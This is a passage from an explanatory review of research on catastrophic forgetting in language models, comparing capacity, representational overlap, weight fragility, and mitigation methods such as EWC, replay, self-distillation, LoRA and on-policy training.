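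Without any protection for old knowledge, small models forget a lot whether or not they have spare capacity, which would hide the effect of capacity. Marek and colleagues therefore added a penalty, which they varied in strength, on the KL divergence between the model's predictions before and during the Spanish training, measured on text the model had generated. The briefly pretrained model improved at Spanish without getting worse at English. The other model got worse at English whenever it improved at Spanish, and the strength of the penalty only changed how much.

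The researchers also trained models of this size on English and Spanish together, in different proportions, until the models stopped improving. None reached a low loss on both languages. This is the best evidence that capacity was the limit, because joint training has no earlier task to forget. A model that is too small to learn both languages together is also too small to retain both when trained on them in sequence.

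Two further sweeps varied the length of pretraining and the size of the model. In both, training on Spanish continued until the model reached a fixed target loss or had gone through the data 100 times. Every model reached the target with a weak penalty but forgot much of its English. With a strong penalty, the small or heavily pretrained models never reached the target. Models with longer pretraining forgot more than others of the same size, and larger models forgot less than smaller ones that had reached the same English loss.

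Matching the models on English loss rules out the explanation that a model with longer pretraining simply has more to lose. Other explanations remain. A small model needs more training text than a large one to reach the same loss, so the models differed in length of pretraining as well as size. A larger model usually also has wider layers, in which random directions overlap less. Marek and colleagues acknowledge that they used size and loss as stand-ins for capacity and never measured how many bits a model had stored. Most of their models had at most 46 million parameters.

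The same pattern appeared with educational web text followed by mathematical text. At any given pretraining loss, larger models forgot less, but the penalty reduced forgetting far more than extra size did. A shortage of capacity therefore sets a minimum amount of forgetting, and ordinary fine-tuning can cause much more than that minimum.

### Fragile weights

Long pretraining might also make a model easier to damage, even if it still has spare capacity. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) compared copies of OLMo-1B, an open language model with about a billion parameters, that its developers had saved throughout pretraining. Before fine-tuning, the copy trained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the one trained on 2.3 trillion. After both were fine-tuned in the same way to follow instructions, the 3-trillion-token copy was 2–3%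 worse on several tests, about level with a copy trained on only 1.5 trillion.

These copies came from a single training run in which the learning rate kept falling, so they differed in learning rate as well as in the amount of text they had seen. To remove that difference, Springer and colleagues pretrained their own models of 15 to 90 million parameters on between 4 and 128 billion tokens, lowering the learning rate to zero at the end of every run. They then added random noise to the weights. The same amount of noise did more damage to the predictions of models that had been pretrained for longer. Beyond some point, the damage grew faster than the benefit of further pretraining, so models with more pretraining performed worse once the noise was added.

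Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate gave the same pattern on mathematics, code and question answering. Even with the best learning rate for each new task, models fine-tuned on four of the six tasks predicted ordinary web text less well once pretraining went beyond a certain length.

Random noise contains nothing for a network to store, so the damage it does can't come from new information competing for space. Springer and colleagues explain it with a linear network of two layers, each $d$ units wide, which learns the components of its task one at a time, strongest first. Learning a component of strength $\sigma$ lowers the loss by $\sigma^2$. But the larger weights it requires also amplify any noise. If every weight then receives noise with standard deviation $\gamma$, learning that component changes the loss after the disturbance by about

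$$(2d\gamma^2-\sigma)\,\sigma$$

With layers 100 units wide and noise of 0.05, $2d\gamma^2$ equals 0.5. Learning a component of strength 2 then lowers the loss by 4 and adds back 1 in noise damage. Learning a component of strength 0.2 lowers the loss by only 0.04 and adds back 0.1, so stopping training earlier would have given a lower total loss. The network can represent any linear task of its size both before and after the disturbance, so it becomes fragile without running out of capacity.

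The two causes may be hard to separate in a real language model. Gardner's calculation for a single neuron showed that the weights have to be set more precisely as the load approaches capacity, so fragility could also be a sign that the network is nearly full. Comparing models of different sizes doesn't show which cause is responsible, because both explanations would predict less harm in the larger models. Springer and colleagues found no such harm in OLMo models with 7 billion parameters pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens, but those models saw at most about 430 tokens per parameter, compared with 3,000 for the smaller model.

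Fragility is a less convincing explanation for the models that couldn't reach the Spanish target. At every step, Marek and colleagues' penalty shows which changes are damaging the old predictions, so the training program can correct them. If a fragile network has spare capacity, training should eventually find weights that suit both languages, although 100 passes might be too few.

### Learning rate

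A lower learning rate often seems to reduce forgetting, but if the number of training steps stays the same, the model may forget less only because it has learned less. Marek and colleagues avoided this confound by comparing models at equal losses. They pretrained 6-million-parameter models on English at several learning rates until each reached a loss of 3.2 nats (about 4.6 bits) per token. They then trained them on Spanish, again at several learning rates, until all had the same Spanish loss.

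Training on Spanish at a lower learning rate caused less forgetting, with or without the penalty on changed predictions. The gains shrank as the rate fell and eventually stopped. At such low rates, the number of steps was inversely proportional to the learning rate, so halving the rate doubled the training time without any benefit.

This fits the gradient formula for interference, which holds only for small steps. A lower learning rate can remove the extra damage caused by large steps, but not the interference that the two bodies of text cause at any rate. Replay allowed the researchers to use a high rate, and so finish much sooner, without the forgetting that a high rate otherwise causes.

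The learning rate used in pretraining also affected forgetting. Among models of the same size and English loss, those pretrained at a high rate forgot less English when trained on Spanish than those pretrained at a low rate. Marek and colleagues connect this with earlier findings that high rates lead to flatter minima, regions where small changes to the weights hardly affect the loss. Because the models matched in size and pretraining loss, the difference suggests that some of the fragility comes from how a network was trained rather than how much of its capacity is used.

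### Learning facts the model did not know

Spanish training data is large and varied, so it is hard to tell which part of it disrupts which earlier knowledge. Single facts are easier to control. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, on questions such as "Where is Paris located?" They first sorted the questions by how well the model already knew the answers. They gave the model each question with ten different sets of worked examples, and for each set they recorded the most likely answer and 16 random samples. They classed a fact as highly known if the most likely answer was right for all ten sets, and as unknown if the model never gave the right answer.

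The researchers then varied the share of unknown facts in training sets of equal size. The model learned the known examples quickly and the unknown ones slowly. Accuracy on other questions peaked after five to ten passes through the data, when the model had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones. Accuracy then fell as the model learned the rest. Leaving out the unknown facts almost completely prevented this decline.

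A simple equation fitted the results, with an $R^2$ of 0.86:

$$\text{accuracy}=36.9+7.3\,k-8.3\,u$$

Here $k$ and $u$ are the known and unknown examples that the model has learned, each as a share of the whole training set. If the set is half known and half unknown, learning the unknown half lowers accuracy by about 4 percentage points. On kinds of question absent from the training set, the coefficient for unknown facts was only −3.0, so the damage was greater on questions similar to those used in training.

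The loss was much larger than average for the facts the model knew best. After 50 passes through a training set of highly known facts, the model still answered 98.4% of other highly known questions correctly. The figure was 97.5% after training on facts for which its most likely answer had sometimes been correct, 73.5% after training on facts it had only ever got right in random samples, and 55.8% after training on unknown facts. The gradient formula predicts this order because interference is proportional to the error on the new item, and a model makes only small errors on facts it already knows.

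Gekhman and colleagues describe these losses as a growing tendency to hallucinate, or give false answers as if they were true. One possible cause is that training on unknown facts teaches a model to answer whether or not it knows. Training may also make the new answers too likely in general. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* cites evidence that their probabilities rise even in unrelated contexts. Or the new facts may displace old ones because the model lacks capacity, or disturb them because their representations overlap.

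### Invented place names

In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) designed an experiment to tell these causes apart. They first reproduced the effect in Qwen 2.5, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. After they trained the model on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts, its accuracy on other well-known facts fell about 15 points from a peak of 93%. When they left out the unknown facts, accuracy stayed near 96%.

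They then replaced the unknown facts with invented ones, each stating that a place belongs to a country. Half of the experiments used names made from pieces of real place names, such as Bergadena, from Bergamo and Pasadena. The others used random identifiers such as Loc_fcfb46ee. The question, the countries and the training settings were the same for both, and the number of new facts ranged from 1,000 to 1,000,000. In every case the model learned all the new facts and still answered at least 90% of the known training questions.

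Training on a million facts about realistic place names lowered accuracy on real facts outside the training set by 39 points. With random identifiers, the loss was between 0 and 4 points at every scale. The model had to learn just as many unknown answers in both cases, so a general habit of answering without knowledge can't explain the difference. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes new answers spreading into unrelated contexts, but that can't explain the difference either, because both sets of names had the same countries as answers. Kaplan and colleagues also tried invented country names and random country labels as answers. With both, realistic place names still lowered accuracy by 38 to 41 points and random identifiers by about 4.

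Random identifiers differ from place names in many ways, so the researchers made two intermediate kinds of name by replacing one or two pieces of each realistic name with pieces of identifiers. Before any fine-tuning, they measured how similar the model's representations of the invented names were to those of real cities. They also trained a linear probe to recognise cities. Then they taught the model 10,000 facts of each kind.

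| Kind of name | Mean cosine with real cities, last layer | Probe's probability of "city" | Accuracy lost, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 0.29 | 2.1 |
| Two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 0.50 | 3.8 |
| One piece replaced | 0.64 | 0.62 | 7.2 |
| Realistic name | 0.71 | 0.71 | 10.3 |

Forgetting increased with similarity at every step. The cosines kept the same order at all but the earliest layers and in two smaller repetitions, though the probe's results kept their order in only one of the repetitions. Because the similarity existed before fine-tuning, it can't be a by-product of the forgetting. But the experiment doesn't separate similar meaning from similar spelling. Bergadena resembles a real city partly because it shares pieces of text with Bergamo and Pasadena. Testing names built from ordinary words, in sentences that make clear they are cities, would help to distinguish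 the two.

Kaplan and colleagues also tracked the representations of real places at a layer halfway through the model during training. They defined drift as 1 minus the cosine between a place's representation before fine-tuning and its representation at a given point in training. Drift rose to about 5% in the first pass through the data, whichever names the model was learning, as the model adapted to the form of the question. It then stayed at that level with random identifiers but kept rising to about 11% with realistic names, so learning about Bergadena altered the representations of real cities that were not in the training data.

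### Accumulated overlap and confidence

To explain these results, Kaplan and colleagues treat the model as a linear associative memory. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece raises the score of Greece for Milan in proportion to the overlap $\rho$ between the keys for Bergadena and Milan. Other new facts push Milan's scores towards other countries. If the answers have nearly random directions in a space of $d$ dimensions, these pushes partly cancel, and their typical total grows as the square root of the accumulated squared overlap $S$. The model forgets that Milan is in Italy when some other country's score overtakes Italy's. The chance of this is roughly

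$$\Pr[\text{forget}]\approx g\!\left(\frac{m}{\eta\sqrt{S/d}}\right),\qquad S=\sum_{j=1}^{M}\rho_j^2$$

where $M$ is the number of new facts, $\eta$ is the learning rate and $g$ is a decreasing function. The confidence margin $m$ is how far the right answer's score exceeded the best wrong answer's before fine-tuning. Doubling the margin allows a fact to withstand four times the accumulated overlap, and halving every overlap has the same effect as learning a quarter as many facts.

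Accuracy fell more on facts the models knew less certainly, which fits the role of the margin. In the experiment with real unknown facts, accuracy on highly known facts had fallen by about 13 points by the end of fine-tuning, while accuracy on facts the model had known only under some prompts had fallen by about 21 points, from 64% to 43%. Two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters showed the same pattern, losing 11–12 points on highly known facts and 18–19 on the others.

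The law is less accurate across different numbers of facts. With a mean cosine of 0.45, a million random identifiers have an accumulated squared overlap of at least 200,000. Ten thousand realistic names can't have more than 10,000, because no cosine exceeds 1. The law therefore predicts more forgetting from the identifiers, but they caused a drop of about 4 points, compared with 10.3 for the names. Kaplan and colleagues call the identifiers' overlap with real places negligible, which is hard to reconcile with a cosine of 0.45. For the law to rank the two cases correctly, the relevant overlap per fact would have to be less than a tenth as large for identifiers as for realistic names.

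One possible explanation is that nearly all of a model's representations share a common component, which raises every cosine. The new facts were spread evenly over the countries, so their effects along that component may mostly cancel out during training. Measuring the cosines again after subtracting the average representation would test this.

The derivation also makes assumptions that the experiments violate. It treats the keys as fixed, although the drift measurements show that they move. It assumes that each new fact has a different answer, but the million invented places shared the world's countries as answers. The final step, from the size of the pushes to a probability, relies on a Gaussian approximation. Kaplan and colleagues present the law as a way to predict which conditions cause more forgetting, not how much. It succeeds when the conditions have the same number of facts, but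 the published cosines do not support it when the numbers differ.

### Capacity against overlap

Kaplan and colleagues conclude that overlap, not capacity, is the main cause of the forgetting they observed, while Marek and colleagues conclude that a model close to saturation has to forget to learn. These conclusions conflict less than they seem to, because the experiments placed very different demands on capacity.

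The experiment hardly tested the model's capacity, according to a rough calculation that appears in neither paper. Specifying one of about 200 countries takes about 7.6 bits, so storing the countries of a million invented places takes about 7.6 million bits. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 1.5 billion parameters can hold 3 billion bits, so the new facts would take up roughly 0.25% of its capacity. Even if the model had been full and had to overwrite old knowledge bit for bit, an evenly spread loss of 0.25% would be too small for the test to detect. A lack of capacity therefore can't plausibly explain a loss of 39 points, but the small loss with random identifiers doesn't show that capacity is unimportant either.

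In one of Marek and colleagues' models with 6 million parameters, the same million facts would fill almost two thirds of the 12 million bits available, so the random identifiers might well cause forgetting there too. However, Marek and colleagues did not control overlap. English and Spanish share an alphabet and many names and words, and nobody has measured how much of the forgetting in the Spanish experiments came from similar representations.

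Separating the effects of overlap and capacity would require varying both in the same experiment. Researchers could pretrain small models on invented facts, so that the number of stored bits is known, and fill them to, say, 20%, 60% and 95% of their measured capacity. Each model would then learn new facts about names that either resemble the old ones or do not, with enough repetition to learn them all. If only overlap matters, the dissimilar names should cause little forgetting, however full the model is. If capacity also matters, forgetting should rise sharply for both kinds of name once the old and new facts together exceed what the model can hold.

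Two controls would make the result easier to interpret. Training a model of the same size on all the facts together would show how many it can hold regardless of order, and any facts it failed to learn would be missing because of limited capacity. Adding random noise to copies of the pretrained models, equal in size to the weight changes from the new training, would show how much of the damage came from the weights being sensitive to any change of that size.

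## Experiments that try to prevent forgetting

Experiments that try to prevent forgetting can also test what causes it. If a training method holds one quantity steady, such as the important weights or the outputs for old text, and the model retains its old knowledge, then changes in that quantity were causing at least part of the forgetting.

### Penalties on changes to the weights

Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) introduced elastic weight consolidation (EWC) in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*. The more the old task depends on a weight, the harder EWC makes that weight to change.

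The derivation treats training as a search for the most probable weights $\theta$ given the data. For two tasks with independent data $D_A$ and $D_B$, Bayes' rule gives

$$\log p(\theta\mid D_A,D_B)=\log p(D_B\mid\theta)+\log p(\theta\mid D_A)+\text{constant}$$

The first term on the right is minus the loss on task B. The second holds everything that the data of task A imply about the weights, so a learner that had this term could discard the data. It is far too complicated to calculate for a large network, but it has a peak near $\theta_A$, the weights at the end of training on task A. At a peak the slope is zero, so for small changes only the curvature matters. Kirkpatrick and colleagues approximate the peak by a Gaussian and ignore interactions between weights, which leaves one curvature per weight and the loss

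$$\mathcal L(\theta)=\mathcal L_B(\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i-\theta_{A,i})^2,\qquad F_i=\mathbb E\!\left[\left(\frac{\partial\log p(y\mid x,\theta)}{\partial\theta_i}\right)^{2}\right]$$

Here $F_i$, the $i$-th diagonal entry of the Fisher information matrix, is the average squared derivative of the log-probability of an answer with respect to weight $i$. The constant $\lambda$ sets how much the old task counts.

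Suppose the new task requires an output to rise by 1, and two weights contribute to it equally, with $F$ values of 100 and 1. Moving both weights by 0.5 raises the loss on the old task by about 12.6. The smallest possible increase is about 0.5, which comes from moving the first weight by 0.01 and the second by 0.99.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested EWC on handwritten digits, shuffling the pixels in a different fixed order for each task. With ordinary training, the network forgot the earlier tasks. A penalty of equal strength on every weight preserved the first task much better but kept the network from learning the second properly. With EWC, the network learned the second task and retained the first. The network had the same number of weights in all three cases, so a lack of capacity can't explain the forgetting under ordinary training. The equal penalty's failure also suggests that which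 weights change matters more than how far they move in total.

"Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks" also tested elastic weight consolidation (EWC) on an agent trained on sets of ten Atari games, returning to each game several times. The agent scored one point for each game it played at human level. Its total stayed below one without EWC, but with EWC it learned several games. The agent also had a few weights specific to each game and a separate store of recent play for each, so EWC was not its only protection against forgetting.

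The derivation covers two tasks. *Towards continual task learning in artificial neural networks* (2021) notes that Huszár questioned the penalty's use on longer sequences of tasks in 2018. For a third task, Kirkpatrick and colleagues suggest adding a second penalty centred on the weights after task B, but those weights already reflect the first penalty. Repeating the Bayesian argument gives a single penalty centred on the task B weights, with the two sets of $F$ values added together.

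A more basic difficulty for language models is that calculating $F$ requires data from the old task, and the developers of most models do not release their pretraining data.

### Replay and penalties on changes to the outputs

Networks with quite different weights can give the same outputs, so a penalty on weight changes can forbid harmless ones. Replay constrains the outputs directly, by adding a loss on old material:

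$$L_{\text{total}}=L_{\text{new}}+\lambda L_{\text{replay}}$$

Marek and colleagues compared two forms of the replay loss. One is the ordinary next-token loss, which trains the model to predict the old text. The other is the KL divergence between the predictions of the original model and the current one at every token. If the original model wrote the text itself, the two have the same gradient on average, because

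$$\mathbb E_{x\sim p_{\text{old}}}\left[-\log p_\theta(x)\right]=\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{old}}\,\|\,p_\theta)+H(p_{\text{old}})$$

and the entropy $H$ of the old model does not depend on the new weights $\theta$. The KL version is less noisy because it compares the probabilities of all possible next tokens, not only the one that the program happened to draw.

A language model can therefore supply its own replay text. Marek and colleagues first tried this with a 2-million-parameter model that learned addition, digit reversal, sorting and modular addition in turn. Ordinary training destroyed its accuracy on the earlier tasks. The forgetting disappeared when a frozen copy of the model generated examples of those tasks before each new one.

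The next experiment used a model with 205 million parameters, pretrained on 30 billion tokens of educational web text and fine-tuned on 10 million tokens of mathematics. The KL penalty gave the least forgetting, and it worked about as well on text the model had generated as on real pretraining text. Next-token replay was only slightly worse.

The larger test used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a model with about a billion parameters whose pretraining data are not public. Marek and colleagues taught it Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware, and measured forgetting on three benchmarks of science and general knowledge. To generate replay text, they gave the model only the marker that opens a document and let it continue. Although the model had been trained as an assistant, it produced text resembling pretraining data, including the beginning of a clinical study and some Python code. They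 also tried text from the training data of OLMo 3, another language model, as a substitute for the real pretraining data.

Both kinds of text almost entirely prevented forgetting when used with a KL penalty. But training on the substitute text with the next-token loss caused more forgetting than fine-tuning without replay. Marek and colleagues say this is probably because predicting the substitute text is itself a new task. The KL penalty only requires the model to keep its existing predictions, whether they are good or bad.

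The model learned the new material while its outputs on old text stayed the same, so weights suited to both existed and training could find them. The unchanged outputs alone are less informative, because a model that gives the same outputs on old text has, almost by definition, not forgotten it. On the benchmarks, a limited sample of text also protected abilities that nobody had chosen it to cover.

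### Self-distillation compared with weight penalties

Kaplan and colleagues compared the two kinds of penalty on single facts, using the 1.5-billion-parameter model that had lost well-known facts while learning 8,000 unknown ones. Their self-distillation method starts with one pass through known questions to teach the model the question format. A frozen copy of the model then becomes the teacher. As training continues on known and unknown facts, a KL penalty keeps the model's predictions close to the teacher's on the same questions.

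Accuracy on old facts outside the training set fell by about 2 points from its peak, compared with about 15 points under ordinary fine-tuning. The weight penalties came much closer to ordinary fine-tuning than to self-distillation, even at their best settings:

| Method | Old facts answered correctly at the end | New facts learned |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 78.0% | 94.6% |
| Weight decay | 80.4% | 90.9% |
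| Equal penalty on all weight changes | 80.9% | 94.9% |
| EWC | 82.6% | 94.8% |
| Self-distillation | 90.8% | 93.4% |

A much stronger EWC penalty raised the first figure to 86.9%, but the model then learned only 44.4% of the new facts. The researchers had to estimate $F$ from a sample of known training questions instead of the pretraining data, which may have weakened EWC. Self-distillation had no access to the tested facts either.

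Kaplan and colleagues argue that a KL penalty on the outputs for some questions protects the answers to others because interference does its damage by raising the scores of wrong answers, which this penalty can detect but a penalty on the size of weight changes cannot. In a test with 10,000 invented place names, they applied the KL penalty only to the teacher's 76 most likely tokens at each position, and forgetting fell from about 10 points to about 3. When they chose 76 tokens at random, it stayed at about 10. The internal representations of real cities also drifted less under self-distillation than in ordinary training on these names.

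Another explanation is that the penalty stops the model from becoming very confident in the new answers. If the two losses have equal weight and the KL divergence uses unmodified probabilities, the total is lowest when

$$p=\tfrac12\,(p_{\text{label}}+p_{\text{teacher}})$$

Kaplan and colleagues used a temperature setting that sharpens the distributions. With this setting, the same calculation gives a new answer a probability of about 0.63 after training if the teacher was certain of a different one, whereas ordinary training pushes it towards 1. The model still gives the new answer, so the fact counts as fully learned in the accuracy figures, but training has changed the shared weights less. Stopping ordinary training of each new fact at the same probability would show how much of the benefit comes from training each fact less strongly.

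Self-distillation gave similar protection in two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, it did not help with weakly known facts, which the model had produced correctly in random samples but never as its first choice.

Training only the attention layers also preserved old facts, with 93.1% correct at the end. But the model learned just 1% of the new facts, so there was little new material to interfere with the old. Training only the feed-forward layers gave almost the same learning and forgetting as training everything. Across all the parts of the network tested, forgetting rose with the number of new facts learned.

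Attention layers can still store facts, since Allen-Zhu and Li found that models without feed-forward layers can store them. Kaplan and colleagues say that preventing forgetting in the two larger models required training a single part of the attention block instead of the whole block. Their detailed figures for the small model show no difference between the two. Freezing is still useful for teaching a format or a style. After training on 15,000 examples of general instructions, accuracy on old facts was 0.9 points below the highest value in any of the runs when only the attention layers were trained, 1.7 points below it with self-distillation, and 7.4 points below it with ordinary fine-tuning. The test had only 229 facts, so each fact is worth about 0.4 points.

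### Low-rank updates

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes each large weight matrix $W$ and adds to it the product of two thin matrices:

$$W_{\text{new}}=W+\gamma AB$$

where $A$ has $r$ columns, $B$ has $r$ rows and $\gamma$ is a scaling factor. The number $r$ is the rank. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 entries and a rank of 16, training adjusts about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. If forgetting depended on the freedom of the weights to change, LoRA ought to reduce it.

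In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024), Biderman, Portes and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on code or mathematics. They measured forgetting by the average score on three tests of common sense and school science. After 20 billion tokens of code, this score was 0.545 with full fine-tuning and 0.617 with LoRA at rank 256. The fully fine-tuned model solved 26.3% of a set of programming problems and the LoRA model 22.4%, so LoRA may have forgotten less partly because it learned less. With programming instructions as training data, LoRA at rank 256 reached about the same programming score as full fine-tuning and forgot less. For mathematics, the two methods forgot nearly the same amount, and full fine-tuning offered the better trade-off between learning and forgetting.

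Marek and colleagues found the opposite in their 205-million-parameter model, where LoRA learned less than full fine-tuning and forgot more. They gave all methods the same low learning rate, while Biderman and colleagues searched for the best rate for each method. Marek and colleagues also measured forgetting by loss on pretraining text, which can show changes that multiple-choice tests miss.

The learning rate is probably the most important difference. Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, fine-tuned GPT-2 and Llama-2-7B at many learning rates and compared all the resulting models, including copies saved partway through training. In the GPT-2 experiments, for every LoRA model there was a fully fine-tuned model that had learned at least as much and forgotten less. Full fine-tuning also gave the better trade-off on Llama-2-7B. When they kept only the rate that gave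 each method its best score on the new task, they reproduced Biderman and colleagues' result. Full fine-tuning can also learn less and forget less at a lower learning rate.

Limiting the rank of weight updates, as LoRA does, can reduce forgetting at particular settings but does not reliably prevent it. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) reports less forgetting with LoRA even at equal accuracy on the new task, but more forgetting for some choices of scaling factor and learning rate. Kaplan and colleagues used one learning rate throughout their experiment with 8,000 unknown facts. LoRA at rank 64 retained 83.4% of the old facts, compared with 78.0% for full fine-tuning, and learned as many new ones.

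Liu and colleagues found that the direction of the weight changes affects forgetting, which agrees with EWC. As in EWC, they use curvature to estimate the damage. A change $\Delta\theta$ raises the pretraining loss by roughly $\tfrac12\Delta\theta^\top H\,\Delta\theta$, where $H$ contains the curvatures and, unlike in EWC, the interactions between weights. AdamW and Muon, two common optimisers (rules for turning gradients into weight changes), leave a model with different curvatures. GPT-2 models forgot least for a given amount of learning when fine-tuning used the same optimiser as pretraining.

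Varying the learning rate during training may also help. In *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026) show that the forgetting caused by one training step is at most proportional to the learning rate times the square root of the current loss. Their method therefore lowers the rate for batches with a high loss and raises it as the model improves. They report 93% less forgetting on average, with the same performance on the new tasks as standard fine-tuning.

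### Training on the model's own answers

In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to reproduce answers from another source. In reinforcement learning, it generates its own answers, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Training on answers from the current model is called on-policy.

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools, using either reinforcement learning or supervised learning, with dozens of settings for each. As the reinforcement-learning models improved at the new task, their scores on unrelated benchmarks hardly changed. The scores of supervised models that reached the same performance on the new task fell much more. A 7-billion-parameter robot-control model showed the same pattern.

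To find the cause, the researchers built a small version of the problem. The old task was to recognise items of clothing, and the new task was to say whether a handwritten digit was even or odd. Any even digit counted as a correct answer for an even image, so many different output distributions were perfectly accurate. Of the measures of change they compared, the KL divergence between the original and the fine-tuned network, measured on the new task, best predicted forgetting on the clothing images, with an $R^2$ of 0.96. Measures of weight change reached 0.34 to 0.58, and changes in the activations about 0.5. In the language models, the $R^2$ for the KL divergence was 0.71.

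Reinforcement learning tends to keep this divergence small. Suppose a network gives a probability of 0.4 to "2", 0.1 to "4" and 0.5 to odd digits, and the image is even. Keeping only its correct answers gives 0.8 and 0.2, which is 1 bit away from the original distribution. No other distribution with perfect accuracy is closer. A supervised label that always says "4" leads to a distribution 3.3 bits away. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward converges to the closest perfect solution. (The proof concerns the KL divergence of the new distribution from the old. The best predictor of forgetting was the divergence in the other direction, though both predicted it well.)

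Two further tests support the explanation. In the first, the researchers calculated the labels that solved the parity task with the smallest possible divergence. A network given supervised training on these labels forgot even less than one trained with reinforcement learning. In the second, a network given supervised training on the answers of a network trained with reinforcement learning matched that network's trade-off. The answers a model trains towards therefore seem to matter more than the training algorithm.

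Lai and colleagues independently found in 2025 that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting, but they attributed this to its use of wrong answers as negative examples. Shenfeld and colleagues tested that explanation by comparing four methods on the chemistry questions. Training only on the model's own correct answers caused as little forgetting as full reinforcement learning. A method that used negative examples from another model behaved like supervised fine-tuning.

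The divergence on the new task can't fully explain forgetting. In Kaplan and colleagues' experiments with invented places, realistic names caused far more forgetting than random identifiers. In both cases the model had to become certain of arbitrary answers, so its predictions on the new task must have changed a great deal, although nobody measured the divergence. The relationship Shenfeld and colleagues found may hold only when the overlap between old and new material stays the same. They acknowledge that they can't explain why a larger divergence on the new task damages old knowledge.

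Reinforcement learning can also only reinforce answers that the model sometimes gives, so it is a poor way to teach that the element of Myrorak is zoridium. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, avoid this limit by placing a worked example in the prompt. The model with the example is the teacher, and the same model without it is the student. The student writes an answer, and training moves its token probabilities towards the teacher's. This teacher demonstrates new behaviour, unlike Kaplan and colleagues' teacher, which preserves old behaviour.

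On a test of software tool use, a 7-billion-parameter model solved 42% of the problems alone and 100% with a worked example in the prompt. The model with the example served as the teacher. Its predictions were 0.68 nats from the original model's, compared with 1.26 for a model after supervised fine-tuning, though a student could end up further from the original model than its teacher. When trained on three skills in sequence (chemistry questions, tool use and medical reasoning), the student learned each one and kept the earlier ones. With supervised fine-tuning, performance on each skill dropped once training on the next began.

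*Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) describes two methods closely related to this one that appeared at about the same time. In one, the teacher receives the solution to a mathematics problem, and in the other it receives error messages. *iSDFT* (2026) criticises the original method for treating the teacher as the complete solution. It argues that training the student to match the teacher completely favours learning over retention as strongly as the method allows, and proposes a more cautious version.

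### Large models and long sequences

These experiments do not support predictions that continual learning, the ability to keep learning without losing old skills, would be solved in 2026. The largest models tested had 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the language models learned at most three substantial skills or four toy tasks in a row. Shenfeld and colleagues say in *RL's Razor* that the link between divergence and forgetting is untested in the largest models. Marek and colleagues warn that a long series of tasks may cause other problems, such as a declining ability to learn. In *iSDFT*, from September 2026, researchers are still adjusting the balance between learning and retention. AI companies may have better methods that they have not published.

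A method that limits forgetting when a model learns one new task may not do so over a hundred, because small losses can add up. If a model lost 2% of its remaining old knowledge in each round of training, it would keep about 36% after 50 rounds. It is unknown whether losses accumulate like this or level off, and testing on a short sequence of tasks isn't enough to tell.

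## Tests of whether forgotten information is still stored

Researchers test whether forgotten information is still in a network's weights by letting performance on old material fall and then trying to recover the information through brief retraining, a probe, a different prompt, an edit to the weights or a similar method. Recovery is evidence of storage only if the method did not itself supply the information.

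### Early relearning results and probes

Two years before McCloskey and Cohen described catastrophic interference, Hinton and Plaut showed in *Using Fast Weights to Deblur Old Memories* (1987) that rehearsing some of a network's old associations can restore others. Palit and colleagues, who review this history, also cite Hetherington and Seidenberg's *Is There 'Catastrophic Interference' in Connectionist Networks?* (1989) as part of the evidence for savings in relearning. They cite work from the 1990s in which training on unrelated associations brought forgotten ones back.

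The return of unrehearsed associations is stronger evidence than savings, which may reflect mere familiarity with the material.

In deeper networks, linear probes often solve old tasks that the network's own output no longer solves. Davari and colleagues, who defined representation forgetting in 2022, have studied this, as have Lanzillotta and colleagues in *Heads Collapse, Features Stay* (2026). Some researchers call such forgetting shallow, but the success of a probe trained on the old labels is weaker evidence that the information is still stored than the return of an old association without rehearsal.

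Zheng and colleagues introduced the term "spurious forgetting" in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025). Brief training on a few old examples undid the forgetting they studied. They concluded that the model had kept its knowledge but lost its alignment with the old task, which is roughly the tendency to use that knowledge in the way the task requires.

### A collapse that reverses itself

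Zheng and colleagues needed old examples to restore the knowledge, but the knowledge lost in the collapse that Palit and colleagues observed returned without any. Palit and colleagues used invented people with six attributes each, such as a birthplace and an employer. Each attribute has between 127 and 221 possible values, which they randomly split in half.

| Set | Used in | People | Answers come from |
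|---|---|---|---|
| A | Pretraining | 2,000 | First half |
| B | Pretraining | 2,000 | Second half |
| B′ | Fine-tuning | 500 | Second half |
| C | Fine-tuning, in a separate run | 500 | Both halves |

A small attention-only transformer learned A and B together until it recalled every fact. When it then trained on C, its recall of A and B declined slowly. Training on B′ hardly affected recall of B at first, but recall of A fell to 12% within about 50 steps. Recall of A partly recovered as the model learned the new people, then gradually declined. In a version with feed-forward layers, recall of A fell to 53%, returned to 93% and later declined to 75%.

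Even at the lowest point of the collapse, the first model ranked the correct answer above all other first-half answers for 86% of the facts in A. A random guess among those answers would be right less than 2% of the time. Restricting the choice to the correct half gives the model one bit of information, but picking the correct answer from the 60 or more in that half takes about six bits, so most of the information must have come from the weights.

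### Why the old facts move together

To explain the collapse, Palit and colleagues built a minimal associative memory. The key of fact $i$ is

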